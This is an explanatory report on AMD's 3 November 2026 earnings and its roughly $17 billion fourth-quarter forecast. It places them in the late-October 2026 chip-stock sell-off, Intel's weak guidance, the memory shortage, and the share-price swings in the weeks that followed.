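# AMD's November 2026 forecast and investors' fears about AI spending

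## AMD, its data-center chips and the fears before its report

On 3 November 2026 the American chip company Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) reported that its data-center sales had nearly doubled in a year. It forecast about $17 billion of revenue for the last quarter of 2026, more than analysts expected. Chip stocks had fallen steeply four days earlier, and many investors doubted that spending on artificial intelligence (AI) would last. AMD's shares rose more than 7% that evening, and MarketWatch, in *Here's why AMD's stock is rising* (2026), interpreted the report as a confident message about AI stocks in general.

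### What AMD sells, and to whom

AMD designs processors and pays other firms to manufacture them. Its data-center segment, now the largest part of the company, sells server CPUs and accelerators. Server CPUs (central processing units) are the general-purpose processors in a data center's computers, and AMD's are called EPYC. Accelerators do most of the computing for AI models. AMD's accelerators, called Instinct, are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally made for video games. A separate client and gaming segment sells chips for personal computers and game consoles.

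A server CPU has a few dozen to a few hundred large cores, each of which can run its own program and decide at every step what to do next. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so a GPU does this far faster than a CPU. The GPU also needs to receive data very quickly, so it uses high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Manufacturers could not make enough of this memory in 2026.

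Until recently, investors more or less equated AI chips with GPUs. That changed during the year as demand for server CPUs surged with the spread of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, according to MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026). An agent uses ordinary CPUs to run programs, search files and query databases between bursts of model computation.

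The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so they run on many accelerators that constantly exchange data. A rack-scale system is a cabinet of accelerators, CPUs and networking equipment that the supplier designs and sells as a single machine. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was already selling such systems. AMD's first is Helios, which combines its MI455X accelerator with Venice, the 2026 generation of its EPYC chips. Helios was in production by early November, according to Reuters' *AMD forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates as data-center growth accelerates* (2026), and AMD planned a larger increase in output before the end of the year.

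The buyers are few and very large. The most important are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that run enormous data centers. AI developers and cloud providers also buy or rent the chips. AMD says Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are running work on the first Helios racks (Dina, 2026, *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time*). Meta alone agreed in February to buy up to $60 billion of AI chips from AMD over five years. With so few customers, a budget change at one of them can visibly affect AMD's sales.

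### How investors read a forecast

Large listed companies in the United States report results every quarter, and many also publish a forecast, called guidance, of their revenue and margins for the coming quarter or year. Analysts at banks and brokerages predict the same numbers, and data firms such as LSEG and FactSet average the analysts' predictions into a consensus estimate.

The average depends on who compiles it. For Intel, AMD's main rival in CPUs, MarketWatch cited a FactSet consensus of $17.1 billion in fourth-quarter 2026 revenue. McKeever (2026), in *Tech Stocks Sell Off as Amazon and Intel Earnings Spook Investors*, cited $17.05 billion from Deutsche Bank. Martin (2026), in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short*, gave only $15.61 billion. The higher figures fit what then happened to Intel's shares much better, because the middle of Intel's forecast range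 was less than 1% below the lowest figure.

A share price responds to the gap between forecast and consensus because investors have already paid for what they expect. If a company forecasts what they expected, they have no new reason to buy or sell. Shares can fall even when a company forecasts growth. The middle of Intel's range, $15.5 billion, was about 13% above the $13.7 billion of revenue it had reported for the last quarter of 2025, but the shares lost more than a quarter of their value in a day. Investors also know that companies have some reason to set forecasts they can beat, so a result slightly above a company's own guidance tends to impress them less than a surprise in the guidance itself.

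Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. Intel's was 43.0% in the third quarter, so 43 cents of each dollar of sales remained for research, overheads and profit. Adjusted figures, also called non-GAAP, leave out certain items, such as share-based pay, that standard accounting rules include. Profit can rise on one basis and fall on the other. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Intel's third-quarter net income fell 18% to $3.3 billion under the standard rules but rose 169% to $2.8 billion on the adjusted basis.

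Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A company can report a healthy profit and negative free cash flow in the same year because accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years it is used, while the company pays much of that cost at the start.

### What investors feared

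Investors' doubts about AI in the autumn of 2026 were of several kinds, and one could prove right while another proved wrong.

The most immediate fear for a chipmaker was that customers would cut their orders. A hyperscaler that loses confidence, or cannot get power for a new site, can postpone buying next year's racks, and its suppliers may lose sales within a quarter or two.

Customers might also want the chips but be unable to finance them. On 30 October, AP's *The sell-off for tech stocks worsens and drowns out strength elsewhere* (2026) linked the pressure on chip stocks to concern that high interest rates could slow data center construction. Interest rates matter more once a company spends more cash than its existing business brings in, because it must then draw down savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference.

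Another rising worry, according to AP, was whether hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in AI would produce enough profit and productivity to be worth it. Dan Coatsworth, head of markets at the investment platform AJ Bell, told McKeever that investors were unhappy to see so much spent "without a clear road map for when, or whether" it would bring a sufficient return. He thought the big technology companies had committed fully to AI, and that the fallout "could be huge" if they were wrong.

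Poor returns would eventually lead to smaller orders, but this could take years. Until then, a customer with plenty of cash can keep buying chips for a project that will lose money, and the supplier's sales will look excellent. A project with good prospects may also stop because lenders have become nervous. Investors can therefore learn a lot about orders from a chipmaker's forecast for the next three months, but less about financing and very little about returns.

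Some investors simply thought the shares were too expensive, whatever happened to AI spending. AP's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026) attributed the 30 October sell-off to worries that enthusiasm for AI had pushed prices too high. AMD was an obvious candidate for such worries because its shares had more than doubled since January and the company had briefly been worth over $1 trillion.

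### The sell-off of late October

Technology shares had been slipping for weeks before the worst day, Thursday 22 October, when AI stocks dragged down markets around the world. The Nasdaq, the American index most weighted towards technology, peaked on 6 October. On Friday 16 October it fell 2.1% (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026*, 2026), and the broader S&P 500 lost 1.1%. On 22 October the Nasdaq fell 2.6% and the S&P 500 lost 1.2%, its worst day since July (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026*, 2026).

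Alphabet, Google's parent company, published its third-quarter results on Wednesday 28 October. The results disappointed investors, and AI investments had caused the company to burn through more cash over the summer than in the spring. Its shares fell by between 12% and 13% on Thursday 29 October, which CBS News, in *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points*, called their worst day since Google went public in 2004.

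Amazon and Intel both reported later that Thursday. Intel's shares fell immediately in after-hours trading and kept falling. Martin's early account put the drop at about 16%. *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed CNBC's figure of 20%. Before the market opened on Friday, the shares were down 25%.

Intel's shares closed down 28.6% on Friday 30 October, their worst day since 1974, according to AP. The fall reduced Intel's market value by about $140 billion. The S&P 500 fell 1.8%, its worst day since June. The Nasdaq fell 2.9%, or 747 points according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside*.

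Chip stocks did much worse than the market as a whole. Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* reports that the PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, was down 9.14% in mid-afternoon, and cites an intraday estimate that the industry had lost about $1 trillion in value. AMD was down more than 9% that morning. In South Korea, the memory maker SK Hynix fell 8.5% and Samsung 4.3%. In Europe, ASML, which builds chipmaking machines, fell 5.5%. The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics fell 3.8%, even though its results and forecast had beaten analysts' expectations the day before. This suggests that by Friday many investors were selling the whole sector with little regard for each company's news.

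Investors worried mainly about Amazon's cash. Its profit fell short of estimates, but reporters and analysts focused on its free cash flow, which was minus $42.4 billion over the previous twelve months. Amazon nevertheless kept to its plan for about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. That reassured chip suppliers that orders were still coming, but there was now more reason to worry about how Amazon would pay for them.

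Amazon's shares also recovered most of their loss during the day. They were down 7% before the opening and 4.4% shortly after it, but closed only 1.4% lower. Stories written on Friday morning make it look as if Amazon fell as much as the other stocks in the rout, but by the close it had clearly fallen less.

### Intel's shortfall and the memory shortage

Intel's revenue rose 21% to $16.5 billion in the third quarter, which ended on 26 September, and its adjusted earnings were well above estimates. But its fourth-quarter forecast was weak. Intel expected revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, a gross margin of 37.1% and adjusted earnings of 25 cents a share, less than half the previous quarter's 52 cents. The earnings forecast was 19 cents below the average estimate, according to Martin's figures. The forecast missed expectations by far more on profit than on revenue, which helps explain why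 Intel lost 29% of its value when its revenue forecast was about 9% below FactSet's consensus.

Intel's two main businesses were moving in opposite directions. Data-center and AI revenue rose 78% to $7.3 billion, that business's fastest growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Revenue from the PC chip group fell 5% to $8.1 billion. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, expected the PC slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027.

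The main cause of that slowdown was the price of memory chips, which had risen dramatically in 2026. This made PCs more expensive and put buyers off. Zinsner also pointed to corporate IT departments with less money for new machines. Research firms estimated that worldwide PC shipments fell by 21% to 22.4%, according to EconoTimes. Intel's PC revenue had dropped far less by September, so it probably had further to fall. John Pitzer, who runs investor relations at Intel, told MarketWatch that the effect "came a little sooner and deeper than we thought".

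The shortfall had nothing to do with weak AI spending. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the "immediate priority" was finding more supply of Xeon, the company's server CPU, and one portfolio manager complained that component shortages were keeping Intel from making the most of demand. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies took it as a good sign that the lower forecast came from PCs and not from a change of course in the data-center group.

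The arithmetic supports them. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel expected sales at its PC group to fall by more than 20%. If that is measured from the third quarter's $8.1 billion, the drop would be at least $1.6 billion. But the midpoint of Intel's forecast is only about $1 billion below its third-quarter revenue, so the rest of the company would have to grow to make up the difference. An October explosion at one of Intel's plants in Israel also cut the forecast by $300 million, nearly a fifth of the gap between that midpoint and FactSet's consensus.

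Strong AI spending did hurt Intel, however, by contributing to a memory shortage. Martin attributes the global shortage largely to the rapid growth of AI data centers. The same few manufacturers supply memory for AI accelerators and PCs, so more memory for accelerators leaves less for PC makers. Samsung warned on 29 October that the shortage could last until 2029. The forecast that set off a worldwide fall in AI-related shares was therefore in good part a side effect of heavy spending on AI hardware. The shortage also threatened AI chip makers, because they could ship only as many accelerators as they had memory for.

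Intel also had its own problems. Its contract manufacturing business reported $6.7 billion of revenue, but Intel excluded $6.3 billion of transactions between its own units from the company's total, and it announced no major outside customer. Jefferies expected Intel's market share to keep shrinking throughout 2027, and Morgan Stanley expected AMD, among others, to grow much faster than Intel in CPUs that year.

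A PC slump would hurt AMD, which also sells PC chips. But PC and console chips together brought in only a little over a quarter of its revenue, and AMD was picking up some of the server sales that Intel was losing.

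## What AMD reported and forecast on 3 November 2026

AMD's revenue in the third quarter, which ended on 26 September, was a record $13.38 billion, 45% more than a year earlier. Analysts had expected $13.09 billion on average, according to LSEG. In August AMD (2026) had forecast $13 billion, plus or minus $300 million, so the result was slightly above the top of that range.

Most of the table below follows Blackwood (2026), *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, which restated the segment figures from AMD's release. The consensus column uses the LSEG averages that Reuters cited. The approximate year-earlier figures are calculated from the growth rates in 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

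| | Q3 2026 | Q3 2025 | Change | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $13.38 billion | $9.25 billion | +45% | $13.09 billion |
| Data-center revenue | $8.55 billion | $4.3 billion | +97% | $8.20 billion |
| Client and gaming revenue | $3.72 billion | about $4.05 billion | −8% | $3.79 billion |
| – Client | $2.95 billion | about $2.75 billion | +7% | |
| – Gaming | $773 million | about $1.3 billion | −40% | |
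| Embedded revenue | $1.11 billion | about $860 million | +29% | |
| Data-center operating income | $2.88 billion | $1.07 billion | +168% | |
| Adjusted gross margin | 56% | 54% | +2 points | |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $2.09 | $1.20 | +74% | $1.95 |
| Standard (GAAP) earnings per share | $1.46 | $0.75 | +95% | |

The data-center segment accounted for all of AMD's growth. Its sales rose by about $4.2 billion over the year, slightly more than the $4.13 billion increase for the whole company, because the other businesses together shrank a little. The segment now brings in 64% of AMD's revenue, up from 47%. Its operating income was about 34% of its own revenue, compared with 25% a year earlier. Much of the cost of a chip lies in designing it, and AMD pays that cost however many it sells, so profit tends to grow faster than sales.

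The year-earlier quarter is a fair base for these comparisons because it included no revenue from shipping the MI308 to China (AMD, 2025). AMD designed the MI308, an accelerator, to comply with American export controls, and its sales have stopped and resumed as government policy has changed.

Within the segment, server CPUs seem to have grown faster than accelerators. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD had previously expected growth of more than 80%. If server sales more than doubled while the whole segment grew 97%, the rest of the segment, mostly accelerators, must have grown by less than 97%. Ordinary processors therefore contributed a great deal to the record quarter, though AMD says AI agents account for a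 good part of the new demand for them.

Laptop chips lifted PC revenue by 7%. Gaming revenue fell 40% because AMD sold fewer console chips and its graphics revenue declined. Combined operating income for PCs and gaming fell by a third, to $573 million. The much smaller embedded segment, which sells chips for cars, aircraft, factories and telecoms equipment, had operating income of $453 million.

Adjusted earnings of $2.09 a share beat every published average of analysts' estimates. 金融界's *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, cites estimates that differ from LSEG's, including earnings of $1.97 a share. Adjusted gross margin was 56%, just below the 56.1% in those estimates. Under standard accounting rules, earnings were only $1.46 a share. Wheatley's *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (2026) confused the two measures, giving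 the adjusted figure of $3.47 billion as net income. The standard figure was $2.43 billion, which includes a $1.1 billion change in the value of warrants that AMD has given to customers. Free cash flow fell 64%, the weakest result of the day.

### The forecast for the fourth quarter

AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the last three months of 2026, plus or minus 3%, or $16.49 billion to $17.51 billion. Even the bottom of that range was above LSEG's consensus of $16.23 billion and Bloomberg's consensus, which was $16.3 billion according to EconoTimes' *AMD Forecasts $17 Billion Quarter as Data-Center Growth Counters PC Slump* (2026). Five days earlier, the top of Intel's range had fallen more than $1 billion short of FactSet's consensus.

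The midpoint of AMD's forecast is 66% above its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 27% above the third quarter of 2026. AMD expects quarterly revenue to rise by $3.6 billion in three months, after rising by $3.1 billion over the previous six. It would also outsell Intel for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*. This would be true even if AMD's revenue is at the bottom of its forecast range and Intel's is at the top of its own, $16 billion.

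AMD expects its adjusted gross margin to fall from 56% to about 55%, close to analysts' average forecast of 55.27%. The most likely cause is Helios, its full-rack system. When AMD sells an accelerator alone, much of the price pays for its own design work. The price of a full rack also has to cover networking, cooling and assembly, and AMD probably cannot charge as large a markup on parts and work it buys from other firms. 金融界 also cites the cost of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit.

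AMD's forecast implies much higher profit despite the lower gross margin. Gross profit was about $7.5 billion in the third quarter, at a 56% margin. The forecast margin of 55% on $17 billion of revenue would raise it to about $9.35 billion. The additional $3.6 billion of sales would bring in about $1.9 billion of gross profit, or roughly 51 cents per dollar. AMD also expects adjusted operating expenses of about $3.75 billion, only slightly more than in the third quarter. That would leave operating income of about $5.6 billion, or 33% of revenue, up from 29%. The lower margin on additional sales matters more for later years, because if racks earn noticeably less per dollar than AMD's other products, the company's gross margin will keep drifting down as racks become a larger share of sales.

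### The data-center sales that the forecast implies

The $17 billion forecast covers the whole company, so an estimate for data centers depends on revenue from AMD's other businesses. In the third quarter the client, gaming and embedded businesses brought in $4.83 billion. If they bring in the same again, data-center revenue has to reach about $12.2 billion, 42% more than in the third quarter. The bottom of AMD's range would require growth of 36%, and the top 48%.

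Assuming that revenue from the other businesses stays level is probably a little generous. Su said that sales of finished PCs had slowed late in the third quarter, and AMD was limiting its shipments to match so that unsold chips would not pile up at PC makers and distributors. If client and gaming revenue fell by a tenth, the data-center segment would need about $12.5 billion, a rise of 47%, for AMD to reach the midpoint of its forecast. Growth in the embedded business could lower that requirement, but the business is too small to lower it much. On any reasonable assumption, AMD was forecasting that its data-center sales would grow by well over a third in one quarter, after growing 27% in the previous one.

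Most of that increase has to come from accelerators. AMD said that in the fourth quarter its data-center AI business would for the first time bring in more revenue than server CPUs. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese summary and partial transcript of the call with analysts, described this as a key turning point. AMD reports the two businesses as one figure. If, for simplicity, the segment is assumed to contain nothing else, accelerators must have brought in less than $4.3 billion in the third quarter, when server CPUs were still ahead. In the fourth quarter they must bring in more than $6.1 billion, which is half of the implied total.

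The growth this requires depends on server CPU sales. If sales of both rose at the same rate, each would grow 42%, but accelerators would not overtake server CPUs. If server CPU sales rose by only 10%, accelerator sales would have to rise by at least 75% in three months. The data-center AI business includes complete Helios racks as well as separate chips, so some of the rise would come from AMD selling more equipment with each accelerator, and revenue would grow faster than the number of accelerators sold.

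AMD has sold server CPUs in volume for years, but it began volume shipments of the MI455X only in the third quarter, and its fourth-quarter forecast assumes that Helios deployments will rise substantially by the end of December. 金融界 notes that a rack system needs processors, memory, networking and cooling to arrive and work together, so a shortage of one component can delay delivery even when the customer wants to buy. A delay of a few weeks at the end of December would push revenue into 2027 even if demand didn't change. AMD's forecast range was 3% either side of the midpoint, slightly wider than the 2.3% for the third quarter and the 2.7% for the second, but about the same as in the two quarters before those.

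### The targets for 2027

On the call, Su also forecast that in 2027 total revenue would grow by more than 80%, server CPU revenue would about double, and data centers would account for more than 80% of the company's sales. She expected the data-center AI business to grow even faster than server CPUs.

According to 东方财富网, Su reminded analysts that in August AMD had expected server revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027 and total data-center revenue to more than double. The forecast that server CPU revenue would double was therefore new on 3 November. Su also said that data-center AI revenue would grow faster than AMD had projected 90 days earlier, and attributed the 80% share of sales to these two upgrades. She explained that customers had expanded their plans and AMD had secured more supply.

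It is less clear when AMD first gave the figure for total revenue. Dina quotes Su as telling analysts, "We have said the overall company will grow greater than 80 percent", which could refer to an older statement or to one made earlier on the same call. 东方财富网 describes the figure as an increase to more than twice AMD's previous long-term growth target, and as the biggest surprise of the day. Su's summary of the August outlook contained no company-wide number, so the figure was probably new.

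AMD's revenue was $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.5 billion in the second and $13.4 billion in the third. If fourth-quarter revenue is $17 billion, the year's total will be about $52.2 billion, 51% more than the $34.6 billion of 2025. Meeting AMD's target of more than 80% growth in 2027 would then take annual revenue above $94 billion. If data centers supply more than 80% of that, as AMD also targets, they would bring in at least $75 billion.

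AMD's 2027 target of $75 billion in data-center revenue is at least 2.2 times the $33 billion to $34 billion implied for 2026. Data-center revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $8.5 billion in the third, and the forecast implies about $12.2 billion in the fourth. Su said that quarter-on-quarter growth had sped up throughout the year, which puts first-quarter revenue between $5.3 billion and $6.7 billion. Server CPU revenue is expected only to double, so accelerator revenue would need to grow to about two and a half times its 2026 level to meet the target. That multiple barely changes whether server CPUs made up 40% or 60% of data-center revenue in 2026.

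The August outlook was already ambitious. If data-center revenue exactly doubled and everything else stayed level, AMD's revenue would reach about $86 billion in 2027, up roughly 64%. The new minimum of $94 billion is about $8 billion higher. It leaves almost no growth for AMD's other businesses, since their one-fifth share would be just under $19 billion, about what they will bring in this year. That fits AMD's expectation that worldwide PC unit sales will fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027.

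To increase its revenue by 80% to $94 billion in 2027, AMD would need to grow by between 13% and 14% in each quarter, ending the year at about $28 billion a quarter. That is close to its recent pace of 16% in the third quarter of 2026 and 12% or 13% in the second. If quarterly revenue instead stayed at the $17 billion forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, AMD's 2027 revenue would be $68 billion, 30% above 2026. The $94 billion target would be much harder to reach if AMD missed its fourth-quarter forecast by a wide margin.

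### How AMD's earlier forecasts turned out

AMD has beaten the midpoint of its own revenue forecast in each of the four quarters since late 2025.

| Quarter | Forecast | Result | Result against midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $9.6 billion ± $300 million | $10.3 billion | +7% (about +3% without sales to China) |
| Q1 2026 | $9.8 billion ± $300 million | $10.3 billion | +5% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.2 billion ± $300 million | $11.5 billion | +3% |
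| Q3 2026 | $13.0 billion ± $300 million | $13.4 billion | +3% |

Much of the largest beat came from one-off sales of the MI308 to China. AMD's forecast of $9.6 billion for the last quarter of 2025 excluded any such sales, as Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* (2025) recorded. AMD (2026) then reported $10.3 billion, including about $390 million from those sales. Without them, revenue would have been about $9.9 billion, at the top of the forecast range but not above it. AMD included about $100 million of Chinese sales in its next forecast, so the first-quarter beat is less affected.

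In May AMD (2026) forecast $11.2 billion for the second quarter, and the result was again just above the top of the range. AMD probably chooses cautious midpoints, since its results keep beating them by 3% to 5%. If it beat its fourth-quarter midpoint by as much, its revenue would be between $17.5 billion and $17.8 billion.

Analysts allow for some of this. In the third quarter of 2025, AMD's revenue was nearly 6% above their average estimate. A year later the gap was about 2%, though the company was growing faster. For the fourth quarter of 2026, analysts had already assumed before the report that revenue would grow more than 20% from the previous quarter, and the midpoint of AMD's forecast was more than 4% above their average estimate.

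The record is good evidence that AMD can predict its sales three months ahead. Large customers plan deliveries well in advance, and AMD knows how many wafers, memory stacks and packaging slots it has secured. Management told analysts that demand exceeded supply. While that lasts, quarterly revenue depends mainly on how much AMD can build, so its forecast is largely a production estimate. Sales would be harder to predict when customers were cutting back, which did not happen in any of these four quarters.

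The record also has little bearing on the 2027 targets. In three months AMD raised its expectation for server CPU growth from more than 70% to about 100%. The increase probably reflected strengthening demand in November, but if customers' plans can change enough in 90 days to add about 30 percentage points to a full-year growth forecast, they could also change enough to remove as much. On the call, Su was asked whether customers would have the money and land for roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD-based data centers planned for 2027. She replied that AMD had planned the expansion with them and knew which sites the chips were going to. As Kovar reports it, she discussed land, power and buildings in some detail but did not say how the customers would pay.

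## How far the forecast calmed investors

AMD published its report after the stock market closed on Tuesday 3 November, with its shares at $483.90. They immediately rose 6.7% to $516.90, according to StockStory's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026), and by a little after 7 p.m. in New York the gain was more than 7%. Among other chip stocks, Arm, which designs CPUs, gained more than 4%, and Intel and Nvidia gained about 2% each.

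Two analysts told MarketWatch that evening that the report was good news for AI stocks in general. Jake Behan, head of capital markets at the fund company Direxion, thought AMD "gave the market a reason to stay with the trade". Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer expected the results to encourage investors across the AI sector. *Dow Eyes 2% Jump as AMD Earnings Ease AI Spending Fears* (Duprey, 2026) appeared shortly before the market opened on Wednesday. Duprey credited AMD with a general rise in share prices, but doubted that one report could rebuild confidence in AI stocks.

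All three based their judgments on trading outside normal hours, when few people buy and sell and a modest order can move a price a long way. AMD's shares lost most of the gain in Wednesday's regular session. They closed up 1.0%, at about $489, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*. Late trading had added more than $50 billion to the company's market value, and about $8 billion of that remained at Wednesday's close.

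The Dow, an index of 30 large American companies, rose 3.0% on Wednesday, but AI chips had little to do with it. Nvidia was one of only three Dow companies to fall. Oil prices fell almost 8%, and the midterm elections had ended months of uncertainty by giving Democrats control of Congress.

### Separating AMD's news from everything else

When several pieces of news arrive within hours of each other, it is hard to say which one moved a share price. Chip stocks were already recovering on Tuesday before AMD reported. AMD gained 3.65% during the day, Broadcom 3.07%, and Micron and Nvidia more than 2% each, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound* (2026). Jay Hatfield, chief executive of the investment firm Infrastructure Capital, called this buying the dip in 财联社's *三大指数涨跌不一，AI科技巨头集体回暖* (2026), a Chinese market report. He saw money moving from steadier technology shares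 such as Apple to riskier chipmakers. Chip stocks had fallen steeply the previous Friday, and rebounds are common after such falls.

Super Micro Computer, which builds AI servers, also published strong results on Tuesday afternoon. TheStreet Pro's *Blue Wave Pops Market, But Can It Overcome Technical Hurdles?* (2026) listed both companies among the news moving the market. Super Micro buys a lot of Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's 2% gain that evening may have come from Super Micro's results.

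Comparing AMD's shares with others over the same hours removes much of this uncertainty. If investors had only become keener on AMD, its shares should have done better than those of other chipmakers. If they had become less worried about AI spending, chipmakers as a group should have done better than the rest of the market.

On Wednesday AMD did better than other chipmakers, which as a group did worse than the market. AMD rose 1.0% and the S&P 500 rose 1.6%, while the VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a fund that holds the shares of large chip companies, fell 2.8%.

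The 3.8 points probably understate the effect of AMD's news, because its shares tend to swing more than the sector's. On 5 November, for example, AMD fell 17% and the PHLX Semiconductor index fell 11.5%. If AMD normally moves about one and a half times as far as other chip stocks, a fall like the fund's on Wednesday would usually come with a fall of about 4% in AMD. On that assumption, the report added about 5 points to AMD's return, which is roughly the gap between AMD and Nvidia in Tuesday's late trading.

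The election also makes the effect of AMD's forecast harder to judge. Governors who favor pausing data-center construction won in several states, including Texas. Gioino (2026) reports in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing construction also passed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 9.9% on Wednesday. Chip stocks might have fallen further without AMD's forecast.

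Tuesday evening is a better time to look for a general effect because most election results had not come in. Nvidia and Intel were up about 2%. Arm rose more, but AMD had also reported very strong demand for server CPUs, which is good news for a CPU designer whatever happens to AI accelerators. A reasonable estimate is that AMD's report lifted AI chip stocks in general by about 2%, though this may be too high because of Super Micro.

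Microsoft and Amazon, which pay for data centers, rose 6.7% and 6.1% on Wednesday, the day after AMD's forecast. Gioino reports that some analysts thought political resistance could deflate an AI bubble gently. If investors bought the two stocks because they expected local opposition to force the companies to spend less, they were still worried about overspending. But relief about the election lifted most large companies, so the gains may not reflect that worry.

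### Why the shares fell after two earlier reports

AMD's shares had done worse after two earlier reports that were also strong. In November 2025 they slipped in late trading although the forecast beat the consensus. In London, where the shares also trade, they closed 2.5% higher the next day, then lost 6.6% and 5.3% on the following two days, according to Stock Analysis' *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. (LON:0QZD)*. The shares fell again in August 2026, when the revenue forecast disappointed investors, according to Reuters' *AMD falls as investors seek bigger AI payoff* (2026).

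The difference from August is fairly simple. Investors had wanted a bigger forecast, and in November they got one.

The difference from November 2025 is harder to explain, because AMD beat analysts' revenue estimates by a wider margin then. The target of more than 80% growth in 2027 also explains little, because analysts tracked by FactSet already expected about 77%, according to MarketWatch.

Investors' mood before the forecast had changed more since November 2025 than the size of the surprise had. In early November 2025 AMD's shares were near a record, so expectations were high. On 3 November 2026 they were 27% below their 6 October record of about $658.52, and Intel had just lost more than a quarter of its value after a poor forecast. Many investors must have feared that AMD would disappoint as well. Part of Tuesday's jump was probably relief that it hadn't, which is a weaker reaction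 than new confidence in AI spending.

### The worries return

On Thursday 5 November chip stocks had their worst day since 2020. The PHLX Semiconductor index fell 11.48%, according to EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026). The Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its largest one-day percentage drop since April 2025, and Nvidia fell 9.3%. Hatfield called the selloff "a true panic" in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026), two days after describing bargain-hunting.

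AMD and Micron each lost more than 17%, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). EconoTimes gives a smaller fall for AMD, 13.53%, but the larger figure fits the following week's share prices much better. The larger figure puts AMD's Thursday close at about $406, 16% below the price before the report. Nvidia was down about 12% over the same two days, so AMD had lost both its gain and its advantage over Nvidia.

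Reporters gave several reasons for the rout. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points in Tech Rout* cited fears that Democratic leaders in Washington and the states would hold up data-center construction. It also quoted David Bahnsen, an investment manager, who blamed valuations "completely disconnected from reality". AP's *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026) added high borrowing costs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) noted that the coverage had not established the election as the sole cause. That seems right, since investors had known the main results for a full day before the rout began.

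AMD's forecast could not have settled any of these worries, because it covered sales only through the end of December. Su said AMD knew which sites would receive its chips, but that was before voters in several states turned against new sites.

The table follows AMD's shares from the report to early December. Prices with "about" are estimates from another day's price and the percentage change.

| | AMD share price | Against 3 November close |
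|---|---|---|
| 3 November, before the report | $483.90 | |
| 3 November, late trading | $516.90 | +7% |
| 4 November | about $489 | +1% |
| 5 November | about $406 | −16% |
| 12 November | about $585 | +21% |
| 13 November | $535.83 | +11% |
| 25 November | about $406 | −16% |
| 27 November | $418.68 | −13% |
| 1 December | $463.70 | −4% |
| 3 December | about $490 | +1% |
| 4 December, 10:43 a.m. | $448.31 | −7% |

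AMD's surge to 12 November began as another rebound, although it looks at first like a delayed success for the forecast. Moadel (2026) reported in *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound* that AMD was up 8% before the market opened on 6 November. It was up 13% later that morning. It went on rising for five sessions in a row and gained 44%.

By then Nvidia was in trouble. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and its shares lost 11% in the four trading days to 12 November. Investors bought shares in its competitors instead, according to 财联社's *AMD“五连阳”累涨超40% 科技硬件链盘后利好频出* (2026). Broadcom gained 24% in the same four days. Jed Ellerbroek, a fund manager at Argent, argued that customers would buy from AMD or Google if either had better chips than Nvidia. That is a reason to expect AMD to win a larger share of AI spending, even if total spending grows no faster.

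Other prices also suggest that the forecast did not calm investors as a whole. CoreWeave fell 6.9% on 12 November, and Nebius, another company that rents out AI computing, fell more than 16% after its results. The Nasdaq closed at 25,366, almost the same as on 3 November.

On Friday 13 November AMD fell 8.45%, while Dell and the optical-equipment maker Fabrinet each lost more than 7%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026) attributed the losses to a change of mood about AI capital spending, because they covered several kinds of hardware company. Some AMD investors may also have been taking profits after a 44% rise.

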